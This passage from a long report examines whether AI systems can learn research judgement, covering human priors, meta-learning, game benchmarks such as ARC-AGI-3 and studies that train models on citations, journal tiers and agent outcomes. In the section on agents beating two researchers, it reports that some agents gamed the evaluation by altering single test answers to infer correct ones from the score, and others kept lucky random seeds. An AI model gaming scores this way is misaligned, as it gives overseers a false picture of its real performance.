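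| Dummy blocks hide where the plain blocks are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of the visual clues about objects are missing | 20 | 40 |

Without the visual clues, people took about eleven times as long. The true figure may be higher, because many players gave up on the hardest version even after the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

General priors mattered more than specific knowledge. Knowing that keys open doors helped, but it helped more to assume that anything distinct from the background is worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. Babies seem to acquire the general priors first. At about two months they expect objects to move as connected wholes, and at three to five months they start grouping similar things, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. The most useful priors may therefore be inherited or learned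 in the first few months of life, and the experiment can't show which.

Familiar graphics leave much of the human advantage unexplained. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. A reinforcement learning program that started with almost no knowledge needed about four million either way. The unfamiliar graphics reduced people's advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600.

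Either a better way of learning or the priors that the new graphics left in place could account for the rest. Players still knew that things fall down, that the left arrow key moves a character left and that games have goals. When Dubey and colleagues also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard themselves, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

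Priors can also stop people from learning. In another game, 30 players saw a princess, assumed that reaching her was the goal, and went straight to her. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward because it came across prizes hidden in the empty space.

Experience and teaching speed up learning when a new problem resembles old ones, but can slow it down when it doesn't. Lucas, Bridgers, Griffiths and Gopnik reported in 2014 that preschool children sometimes beat adults at working out which blocks made a machine light up. Adults tended to assume that each block worked by itself, while children more readily accepted evidence that it took a combination. Bonawitz and colleagues found in 2011 that children explored a toy less, and discovered fewer of its functions, after a teacher showed them what it did. A mentor's taste could likewise be a handicap for a researcher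 working in a field the mentor doesn't know.

### How much can a genome hold?

Zador calculated that the human genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or six billion bits. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and it takes around 37 bits to specify which of 100 billion neurons each one leads to. A complete wiring diagram would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

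The genome is too small to hold anything like the full contents of an adult brain. It contains rules for growing one, and these can still produce quite specific behaviour. Deer mice, for example, dig their own species' type of burrow even when raised by foster mothers of another species. A useful prior may also take up very little space. A millionth of the genome holds 6,000 bits, and 30 bits are enough to single out one rule among a billion. Selection is a more serious obstacle than space, because evolution could only have stored hints that helped our ancestors have children.

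A method of learning can also be compact. Zador gives the example of an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. The instruction fits in a sentence, but following it produces a network with far more detail than the sentence contains. A later paper on the same idea, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, argues that having to encode a brain's design in a small genome favours simple circuits that an animal can reuse in new situations.

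This supports Sutskever's guess that people have a simple general principle of learning rather than a complicated prior. But the principle would also be inherited, which makes it a prior in the broad sense used here. Zador also points to a theorem that no learning method does well at every possible problem, so even a very general one must favour some kinds of problem. The disagreement is about whether people inherit mostly knowledge or mostly a method. This matters because AI developers could supply missing knowledge with more data, but might have to invent a missing method.

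Zador sees no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's brain lacks. If he is right, a new principle of learning can't explain why people can do mathematics. The explanation may be a greater capacity for an old kind of learning, together with language and many years of school.

### Childhood compared with pre-training

Sutskever's third step rules out evolution as the explanation for mathematics and coding, but not school. Twelve years of school, at 180 six-hour days a year, is about 13,000 hours, including about 2,000 of mathematics if there is one hour-long lesson a day. A student who learns to program in 100 hours has already spent twenty times as long practicing with symbols, rules and step-by-step procedures.

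Pre-training plays a similar role for a language model, but with far more words than a person encounters. If someone hears and reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years, they take in about 220 million words. GPT-4 was trained on an estimated ten trillion tokens, which is about 7.5 trillion words, or roughly 34,000 times as many.

The comparison reverses if we count all sensory input. A human eye sends the brain very roughly ten million bits a second, or about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits over 20 years of waking hours. Ten trillion tokens take up about 3 × 10¹⁴ bits as text, less than a tenth as much. Most of what the eye sends is repetitive, since a child may look at the same bedroom wall for years, so neither count is a fair measure of how much there was to learn.

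The kind of data may matter more than the amount. Toddlers who drop a spoon see the result of their own action and can immediately repeat it. Teachers choose problems at the right level and point out mistakes. In pre-training, a model is trained on text about what people did, in whatever order it arrives, and can't test anything. Sutskever told Patel that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it "much more deeply", and that he doesn't think pre-training has a human counterpart.

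Very little of childhood concerns research, while a language model's pre-training includes many papers. But a student has years of experience of starting things, getting stuck and giving up, which may be better preparation than reading papers for judging when to abandon a project.

### Slow training that produces a fast learner

Evolution and childhood both took a long time to produce someone who can learn quickly. AI researchers call this arrangement meta-learning. An outer loop trains a system slowly on many different tasks, and an inner loop is the system's own quick learning on each one. The outer loop looks for settings θ that minimise

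E[L_T(A_θ(D_T))]

T is a task drawn at random from a family of tasks, D_T is the system's small amount of experience with it, A_θ(D_T) is what a system with settings θ learns from that experience, and L_T measures the errors it then makes on new cases. E is the average over all tasks. The system is learning how to learn tasks of that family, rather than memorizing any one of them. Zador describes animals in the same terms, with evolution as the outer loop and a lifetime of learning as the inner one.

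Suppose, for example, that half of all gambling machines pay out on 90% of plays and the other half on 10%. A system that has practised on thousands of these machines wins once on a new one. It can infer a 90% chance that this is one of the good machines, so it estimates the chance of winning the next play as 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. A beginner who considers every payout rate equally likely would estimate 67% after one win, and would need about four wins in a row to reach the practised system's estimate.

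The practised system learns fast because it has a good prior about gambling machines, which it learned slowly, though to an observer it seems to have a better way of learning. Given a machine that pays out half the time, it will draw conclusions too early and do worse than the beginner. Fast learning on its own is therefore poor evidence of a better general method, in people as well as in artificial systems.

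Language models do something similar when they learn from the text in front of them, which is called in-context learning. A model shown a few examples of an invented code can often use it correctly, although none of the model's adjustable numbers have changed. Pre-training acts as the outer loop, giving the model practice at learning from context over trillions of words. Every document has its own names, style and subject, and a model predicts the later words better if it picks these up from the earlier ones.

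A model loses what it learns this way when the text is gone, unless something saves it. People keep most of what they learn from one day to the next without writing it all down.

### People and models on unfamiliar games

The first step of Sutskever's argument, that people learn better than models, can now be checked, because several groups have given people and AI systems the same new games and compared how fast they learned.

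*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared AI programs with records of 32 people learning simple games with hidden rules. Reasoning models, which had to learn in context, needed about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time. Two reinforcement learning programs without pre-training needed orders of magnitude more. But a program called EMPA, whose designers had given it a list of the kinds of rules such games can have, came close to human speed without pre-training.

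In this comparison, learners with useful prior knowledge, whether from reading or from a programmer, learned faster than those without it, as we would expect if priors explain most of the difference. It isn't a clean test, because the fast learners also used different methods, and the models' instructions included general hints about this type of game.

After winning a level once, people still had an advantage, needing a median of 32 steps to win it again while the models needed 45 to 88. The models often needed more steps because they replayed their first winning route even after noting a shorter one, though the larger models did this less. People also solved 75% of the levels, compared with 65% for the best model.

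In *Language and Experience* (2025), people and a computational model had ten lives to learn each of ten new games. The median person solved nine games and the model solved all ten.

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made the rules harder to guess. In one of their 20 text games, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't, so knowledge of real offices misleads players. Players got five or ten attempts at each game. Between 21 and 30 college students played each one, for pay and a chance of a bonus.

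| Player | Best score (average over games) | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Average student | 43.6 | 10.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 23.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Anthropic's own agent software | 81.8 | 27.1 |
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 21.6 |

The leading models scored nearly twice as high as the average student and improved by more than twice as much. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best students beat every model, but the last row shows the top score among more than 20 people, picked separately for each game, while the models' scores are averages of three tries. Some of the models' advantage over the average student may be due to effort and tools, since the models could write programs to work out the rules and the students couldn't.

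The models' improvement came from experience. Claude Opus 5 gained 11.4 points when it could reread its earlier attempts, and lost 5.1 when it couldn't. When the characters and layout changed between attempts, it learned almost as fast as when they stayed the same, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 learned less than half as fast. Sutskever's complaint that models generalise badly therefore applies much more to some models than others.

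People may explore more than models. After a setback, the top three students on each game reached a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time (13 of 39 cases), compared with 22% for Claude Opus 5. With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. But the game records show models settling for a strategy that partly worked. In one game about making gems, a model tried a few combinations, decided that more valuable gems were impossible, and kept repeating the recipes it knew, as a researcher with the same habit would choose safe projects.

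### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known comparison is a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the games' designers tried to exclude acquired knowledge. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols such as keys, and they come without instructions. Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, things can be inside other things, gravity pulls and some objects pursue goals. These ideas include the priors that Dubey and colleagues found most useful to people, so if anything the design favours human players.

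The score compares the number of actions a player takes with the number first-time human players needed. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so a player who takes twice as many as people did earns about a quarter of the credit for a level (*Schema*, 2026).

In March 2026, the leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning. The model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with such software and 70.3% without it, and that Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score, 81.2%.

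The human standard is lower than the phrase "humans can solve 100%" suggests. *VISTA* (2026) notes that ten people tried each game, and the organisers kept the games that at least two of the ten finished. The comparison is with typical members of the public, not especially good puzzle solvers.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues that the surrounding software produced the 99.9% score. The software clearly matters, since GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with it even when reasoning effort was set to none. But it supplied memory, not knowledge of the games. With the standard version, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and a person who forgot everything else between moves would struggle too. The higher score is a better guide to how well the model learns, though the lower one is fairer for comparing companies.

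Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but says that nobody knows how robust the ability is. Developers may also have trained their models on many similar puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their numbering of colours even though the question didn't include it. If developers did so here too, the models learned quickly because of a prior acquired through slow training, as with the gambling machines.

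The leading models now learn short games with frequent feedback about as quickly as ordinary people, and often more quickly, so the first step of Sutskever's argument no longer holds for such games. It may still hold for skills that take months to learn, such as research, where nobody has run a comparable test.

### "Cannot supply" or "has not yet supplied"

Suppose a model learns to choose research projects more slowly than people do. It may lack a prior that current training methods could supply with more data or a different kind of data. Or pre-training followed by reinforcement learning may be unable to supply that prior at any realistic scale. A single test can't distinguish these explanations, but they predict different results when the training changes.

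| Change | If training has not yet supplied the prior | If training cannot supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, better memory and tools | The gap may shrink | The gap remains |
| Same training method, more varied tasks | The model learns faster even on unfamiliar kinds of task | The model improves only on tasks like those in training |
| New learning method, same data | Little further improvement | The gap closes |

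For puzzle games, there is good evidence in the first row. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once the model could keep its reasoning and summarise long histories. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the same model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened. Its score on the public games reached 95%, compared with 13% in an ordinary run. The model already had the necessary ability, though someone who saw only the 13% could have concluded that its training had not provided it.

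The second row is harder to judge. Standard scores rose from below 1% to 81% within nine months, which looks as if training supplied what was missing. But AI companies don't publish enough about their methods for outsiders to tell whether they used more of the same training or something new. If they changed the method, the sceptics could say that the training of early 2026 was inadequate.

A prior that is built into a learner might also be learnable through training. The reinforcement learning program that Dubey and colleagues tested had wiring that helped it treat similar-looking things alike, but later image networks without that wiring learned to do the same from larger collections of pictures. To claim that current training can't produce some human prior, one therefore has to show that more data doesn't help. Those who claim that training just hasn't produced it yet should say how much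 more data would be enough, because otherwise no failure could count against their claim.

Meta-learning is harder to apply to research taste than to games because its outer loop needs many tasks, and nobody can generate a million year-long research projects with known outcomes the way a developer can generate a million puzzle games. Current training might be able to supply the prior in principle but lack the data, unless what a model learns from shorter tasks carries over to longer ones.

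Researchers could test this with records of thirty projects, including the failures, from a field that opened after a model's training ended. The model and about 40 new doctoral students would see the projects one at a time, in different random orders, and predict each outcome before learning it. Accuracy on the first few projects would show what each brought to the field, and the rise over the rest would show how much they learned from outcomes. With 40 students, a rise in accuracy from 55% on the first ten projects to 65% on the last ten would probably be detectable.

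The developers would then train the model on project records from other fields, doubling the number of records several times and repeating the test after each doubling. If the model learned the new field faster each time, current training would be supplying the missing prior. If its learning speed stayed the same and the students still learned faster than it did, Sutskever's unknown principle would become a much more likely explanation.

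## Have AI systems acquired research judgement, and from what signals?

AI developers can train a model on research that people have already done, rather than waiting for it to finish thirty projects of its own. Researchers have finished millions of projects, and anyone can look up where the papers appeared and how often other people cited them. These records supply the label, or correct answer, that each training example needs, and a model can train on them in days.

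Since 2025, several groups have trained models on such labels, and others have tested general-purpose models on research decisions. Some of these systems judge papers or proposals, some propose ideas, and some steer a project already under way. What their success implies for the argument from human researchers depends on how many labels they needed and who supplied them.

### Learning from citations

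*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, by a team mostly at Fudan University, trained a language model to pick the more cited of two papers. The team built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with a clear difference in citations within each pair. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one. It received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 otherwise. The labels therefore came from all the researchers who had cited these papers.

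The team then tested the model on new pairs, showing each pair in both orders. They counted an answer only if it was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for the best trained model.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Which paper has more citations | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| The same question for papers from 2025, after the training period | 71.7% | 83.1% |
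| Which conference submission got better review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Which paper got more attention online | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations in physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Citations in mathematics, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |

What the model learned carried over to later papers and other measures of success, but less well between fields. In fields other than computer science, training on computer science alone gave between a third and a half of the improvement that training on all fields gave, although it also used fewer pairs.

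Training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points when both papers were by the same computer science professor, in the same subfield and quarter of the year. The Q model treats all variation between one scientist's papers as luck. Some of it is evidently predictable from an abstract, and part of that may come from good project choice.

But GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 81.6% on the first test. With 1,000 pairs, that is too close to the smaller model's 82.7% to distinguish the two. A large general-purpose model had already learned about as much of this skill as a smaller one had after training on hundreds of thousands of citation labels. Each doubling of the training data improved the smaller model by roughly the same amount. If that held from the first pair, which is doubtful, thirty pairs would have added about three of the 13 points.

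In an earlier test, TastyBench (December 2025), leading models did badly at ranking 38 papers by how fast they gained citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared descriptions of the papers' core ideas two at a time. The task was harder than the Fudan team's because all the papers were on one narrow topic, improving language models' reasoning, and had at least 20 citations. The descriptions also left out the results. When Gemini could read each paper's introduction and methods, which often discuss the results, its ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the actual ranking.

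### What citation labels leave out

Abstracts usually include a paper's findings, so the Fudan team's model had information that nobody has when choosing a project. It learned to recognise papers that people would cite, which is easier than recognising projects that will lead to such papers.

Predicting popularity also seems easier than predicting whether an idea works. When Wen and colleagues asked which of two AI ideas would perform better, leading models of early 2025 did no better than chance, and a GPT-4.1 model they had trained for the task got only 64% right.

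The Fudan team acknowledges that some influential papers get few citations at first. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) add that citations depend on the authors' networks and the journal's prestige, and don't yet exist when someone has to decide whether an idea is worth pursuing.

Citations could become a worse measure if researchers took advice from a model that maximises predicted citations. Such a model will tend to recommend topics that are already popular. If many researchers followed its advice, they would crowd into the same topics and cite each other. The advice would then look correct even if the work was not worth doing.

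### Learning from journals

Gong and colleagues used journals' decisions as labels instead. Experts sorted journals in each of eight social sciences into four tiers, from exceptional to limited. The researchers reduced each article to a short pitch containing its research question and theory, without its methods, results or authors. A model had to predict the journal's tier from the pitch alone. Random guessing among the four tiers would score 25%.

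They fine-tuned models in each field, training an existing model further on new examples. In management, they used 4,479 pitches and recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who each rated eight of the 120 test pitches.

| Who predicted the tier | Accuracy in management |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| 11 leading general-purpose models, on average | 31.1% |
| Individual editors, on average | 36.2% |
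| Majority vote of the editors, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |
| A similar model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 | 46.7% |

The fine-tuned model clearly did better at this task, but the comparison exaggerates how much better it is at telling good ideas from bad ones, because much of the task is knowing where one tier ends and the next begins. Six of the 11 general-purpose models never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. The editors also drew the boundaries in different places, though they agreed moderately well on which pitches were better.

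Comparing two pitches directly avoids the problem of deciding where one tier ends and the next begins. GPT-5.2 identified the higher-tier pitch in a pair 78.7% of the time without special training. GPT-4.1 did so 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% after. The editors did not take this test.

A model can also improve its accuracy by learning which subjects each journal publishes, though subject has little to do with quality. This could help explain why the best accuracy ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

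Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning in management, but it reached only 40.3%. They suggest that putting this kind of judgement into words makes it worse. Another possible reason is that the reward contains less information than the label. When a model guesses at random among four equally likely tiers, seeing the correct tier provides two bits, while learning whether the guess was right provides 0.81 bits. The Fudan team's model chose between only two papers, so the reward identified the correct one even when the model chose wrongly, and it contained as much information as the label.

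The model trained on older articles still beat the editors' vote but lost much of its advantage. It put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, apparently because journals had become more selective. Researchers who rely on lessons from projects they finished ten years ago have the same difficulty.

### Proposing ideas

The Fudan team also used a small version of its judge to train a model that proposes ideas. The training set contained 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025. For each paper, the model wrote several ideas for follow-up research, and the judge compared every pair. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

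Three leading AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time. When the team used a judge that had never seen citation labels, the figure was 73.0%, so the labels account for only about a quarter of the improvement over an even split. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so the evidence consists of AI models' opinions.

*IdeaTaste* compares models' ideas with what human researchers did next. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas, based on the literature up to 2025. The proposals covered the same tasks and methods as papers from 2026 but rarely matched their concrete approaches.

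Expert reviewers doubted that the proposals matching no paper were good ideas that everyone had missed. They rated the work without knowing who had written it, and the models' proposals compared worst with the human papers on expected success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst of all. These ratings are weak evidence, since Si and colleagues found that such ratings barely predict how ideas turn out. The comparison also favours people, because a paper from 2026 usually describes a project that worked.

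These results seem to contradict Hall and Myers, who found models better at designing studies than at picking questions, but the two tests set different standards. A model does well on direction in *IdeaTaste* if it works on what everyone else is about to work on, while Hall and Myers asked for a better question than an expert had chosen.

### Learning one researcher's taste

A doctoral student can learn a supervisor's research taste from far less data than 720,341 pairs of abstracts. Two projects from late 2026 tried to teach AI systems one person's taste.

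Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, collected 400 real research requests and had AI models write five ideas for each. Two doctoral researchers rated all 2,000 ideas on a five-point scale, and three AI models rated them too. Training had three steps, which Gu and colleagues repeated for each rater:

1. A reward model learned to predict the rater's scores, using the ideas for 320 of the requests.
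2. A smaller model wrote eight ideas for each training request. Another AI model rewrote them in neutral language, so that persuasive wording wouldn't help, and the reward model scored them.
3. A separate judge took off points for faults such as an impractical plan or an invented gap in the literature. The smaller model learned from the combined score by reinforcement learning.

For the remaining 80 requests, the reward models ranked pairs of ideas the same way the researcher did 76.6% of the time for one researcher and 80.0% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The true figures are probably slightly lower, because Gu and colleagues used the same requests to choose the best version of each model.

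The reward models mostly learned preferences that the two researchers shared. Each researcher's model predicted the other researcher's preferences about 75% of the time. In a test with one of the AI raters, removing the general quality judge hurt the results more than removing the personal reward model. The final ideas were only slightly more appealing than those of GPT-4.1, a much older model. The two researchers preferred the tailored ideas in 36 of 60 comparisons, and a result at least that good would occur about 8% of the time by chance.

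Gu and colleagues didn't test smaller sets of ratings, so we can't tell how quickly accuracy rose as ratings were added. A student who hears three verdicts in each weekly meeting would need about 13 years to hear 2,000.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, used far fewer. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each compared 25 pairs of proposals. The system learned from 15 of the comparisons and had to predict the other ten. It works as follows:

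1. GPT-5.5 scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty, importance and depth.
2. A formula turns the differences between two proposals' scores into a prediction. Its starting weights come from a vote by three AI models, which could see how the research had turned out and how other researchers received it.
3. A teacher model with access to the same later evidence examines the system's mistakes and rewrites its instructions. A change stays only if it reveals no results and improves predictions on other proposals.
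4. The system adjusts the weights to fit one researcher's 15 comparisons. It can also add rules for that researcher, but only if they correct earlier mistakes without causing new ones.

The formula is

U(A, B) = Σ wₖ[sₖ(A) − sₖ(B)] + Σ αᵣ[aᵣ(A) − aᵣ(B)]

where sₖ is a proposal's score on criterion k, wₖ is the weight of that criterion, aᵣ is how far rule r applies to the proposal, and αᵣ is the weight of the rule. The system predicts that the researcher will prefer A if U is positive.

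Fan and colleagues used a cheaper model, GPT-5.4 mini, to see how accuracy changed with the number of comparisons. Comparisons that the researchers felt sure about count for more.

| Comparisons from the researcher | Accuracy on the other ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% |
| 5 | 53.5% |
| 10 | 58.0% |
| 12 | 60.3% |
| 13 | 64.8% |
| 14 | 59.9% |
| 15 | 61.3% |

Accuracy rose by about seven points, though not steadily. The seven researchers supplied only 70 test comparisons, so the rise amounts to about five more correct answers.

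With the stronger GPT-5.5, personal feedback made almost no difference. The system scored 68.0% before seeing any of a researcher's comparisons and 69.3% after all 15, a gain of about one correct answer. But when Fan and colleagues started from random weights and the original instructions, the same 15 comparisons brought accuracy to 67.0%. The test set was small, so these results only suggest that a few examples can be enough once someone has reduced taste to six scores and the model can already assign them sensibly.

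Fan and colleagues also report much lower accuracy, 47.9%, when GPT-5.5 simply reads the 15 comparisons and predicts the rest. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which requires the same answer whichever order the two options appear in. Chance accuracy is therefore 50% for the formula, which always answers consistently, but 25% for a model that guesses separately each time.

The system can predict some of the differences between individual researchers' choices. Two of the researchers disagreed on five of their ten test pairs, and the full system predicted both researchers' choices correctly on three of those five. Personal feedback raised its accuracy from four to eight out of ten for one of them but lowered it from seven to six for the other.

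Of the trained systems, this one comes closest to the number of examples a person gets. It learned from 15, which a student who hears three verdicts a week would get in five weeks. But these examples are a researcher's opinions, not project outcomes, and nobody checked whether the preferred proposals led to better research. The experiment therefore resembles learning from a mentor more than learning from finished projects, with the starting weights serving as a prior.

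### Choosing the next step

To test how well models steer research, Anthropic used records of its researchers' sessions with the company's coding agent from January to March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Anthropic gave models only the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The judge preferred the model's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

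Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so a model could win by suggesting almost any sensible alternative. The judge also knew that the researcher's choice had gone badly, but could not know how the model's would have turned out. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time.

Together, the two figures give a model's overall win rate against researchers. If researchers choose poorly in a share e of all moments, and the 20% applies to the best model too, that model wins 0.64e + 0.20(1 − e) of the time. This exceeds one half only if researchers choose poorly in more than 68% of moments. Models can probably help researchers notice mistakes, but the test doesn't show that they have better judgement than researchers.

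The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because every model was tested on the same moments. It suggests that general progress in training improved this skill, although the training signals responsible are unknown.

Jaffe and Sherburn had models and human experts direct experiments on eight fixed problems, and measured how much computing each needed to reach a given score. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

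Those problems came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of an older model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop could be due to chance because there were only four problems, and the experts had known the scoring method. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 model solutions and found no truly new component in any of them. They found none in the human experts' solutions either, so this is not evidence that people are more inventive.

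### Agents that beat two researchers

AI agents have also taken on a whole research problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker and less accurate one. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

PGR = (S − W)/(C − W)

Here W is the weak model's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and S is its accuracy after training with the new method. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

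The agents had advantages besides good judgement. The researchers only tuned earlier methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many solutions as they liked and see a score each time, which made the final test part of their feedback. Some cheated by changing the answer to one test question at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best.

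The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another worked only on mathematics. The team applied a third method to a larger model with Anthropic's production systems, and it improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect that they could have gotten a larger improvement from it.

People made the strategic decisions. They chose the problem, defined the score and gave each agent a different general direction to explore. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. The team also tried giving agents a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. This worked much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded sensible failed.

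Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest that if we judge taste only by results, "it's debatable whether we need taste or just diversity". That is reasonable when each training run takes less than two hours and a computer can score the result, because a team that can test a hundred ideas in a week has little need to know beforehand which is best. Trying many different ideas doesn't help much with projects that take a year, or whose value depends on what other people do with them.

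The agents learned from their own results during the project and could read each other's findings. But they saw frequent scores and detailed logs, and everything they learned was about one problem. Nobody tested whether the experience made them better at choosing the next problem.

### Learning from agents' own outcomes

The closest effort to teach judgement from the results of agents' work concerns smaller decisions. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, collected 2,677 attempts by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 at software engineering tasks, with a record of which passed their tests. They looked for forks, where two attempts at the same task took different directions and only one succeeded, or where an agent abandoned one direction and then succeeded with another. After filtering, they had 390 engineering forks, plus 112 from research tasks.

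Pan and colleagues split the engineering forks into two halves with no tasks in common, trained a model on one half and tested it on the other. Each half had about 195 labels, all from recorded outcomes. Learning only which direction had won would have encouraged the model to memorise the answers, so they gave a copy of the same model the winning direction and had it write out the reasons for that choice. The first model then learned to produce this reasoning without seeing the answer.

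Its accuracy on forks from new tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. Guessing would score 25%, because both orders had to be right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.9% without this training. Training on about 200 outcomes can therefore measurably improve a model's judgement when it already knows a lot about programming.

These outcomes were much more informative than a researcher's. Both attempts at a fork began in the same situation, so the difference in their results was good evidence about that one decision. A researcher never sees the same project continue in two ways. Human reviewers with a clear preference also agreed with 98.8% of the labels, which suggests very little noise. Without noise, 195 yes-or-no labels can provide up to 195 bits, more than fifty times what a researcher could learn from thirty outcomes if 30% of them are misleading.

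Pan and colleagues then had the student advise another agent on 41 new tasks, and the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. But the advice was about decision points that the researchers had found in earlier attempts at the same tasks. They didn't test random advice, so part of the gain may have come from telling the agent where the difficult decisions would be.

The results are least encouraging for decisions whose outcomes take a long time to appear, and choosing a research project is an extreme case. Across 14 models without the special training, accuracy averaged 62.3% when the evidence was already visible at the fork. It fell to 21.0%, no better than guessing, when the evidence appeared only after substantial further work. Allowing two of the models to reason for longer made no difference.

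None of these systems learned to make better strategic choices from a few dozen outcomes of its own projects. The table compares the signals they used and includes Faraday, the research agent that learned from a rubric.

| System | Labels or feedback | Source | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* | 720,341 pairs | Researchers who cited the papers | Judging |
| Idea generator in the same project | Rewards for ideas based on 4,000 papers | The trained judge | Proposing |
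| Gong and colleagues | 4,479 pitches in management | Journals' decisions | Judging |
| Wen and colleagues | 6,000 pairs | Published test results | Judging |
| Gu and colleagues | 2,000 ratings per person | One researcher | Judging and proposing |
| Fan and colleagues | 15 comparisons per person, plus shared starting weights | One researcher, plus three AI models | Judging |
| Pan and colleagues | About 195 forks | Results of other agents' attempts | Steering |
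| Wen, Qiu and colleagues | Unlimited scores, with no further training | Automatic test | Proposing and steering |
| Faraday | About 53,000 graded attempts | AI judge with a rubric | Steering |

For some kinds of judgement, developers can replace rare outcomes with many labels that are easy to collect. This avoids the problem of sparse reward but does not show that sparse reward is enough. A model trained on 720,341 pairs has access to the experience of a whole field, as a researcher does to a lesser extent through colleagues and papers. The fourth step of the argument from the human case, that a machine could learn taste from as little reward as a person gets, remains untested.

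Agents can now finish small projects in hours, so it is practical to test directly whether they learn research judgement from project outcomes. One group of agents would choose thirty projects, one after another, and receive a final score for each that they couldn't work out from their own experiments. A second group would receive the same kind of scores in shuffled order. If the first group went on to choose better projects than the second, it must have learned from the outcomes.

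Easily collected labels also have limits that collecting more won't remove. A new field has no citations or journal tiers to learn from, and a model that learns a field's judgements will also learn its prejudices. Published records also leave out most failures. Agents could help because they automatically record every idea that didn't work, and Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest training later agents on these logs. Thousands of agent projects would provide a record of failures that no human field has kept, but only for the kinds of project that agents can run and a computer can score.

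## What do forecasters and AI companies infer from the human case?

Nobody has tested whether a machine can learn research taste from a few dozen outcomes, but AI companies and forecasters have to assume an answer when they estimate how fast AI research will speed up. Sutskever takes human learning as proof that a machine could learn equally well. Most of the others argue from past AI progress instead.

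### One more ability?

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that taste "might be just another AI capability", one that models fail at for a while and then master. Its precedents were explaining why a joke is funny, working out what other people are thinking, and solving linguistic riddles. It also pointed to models' rising scores at proposing a researcher's next step.

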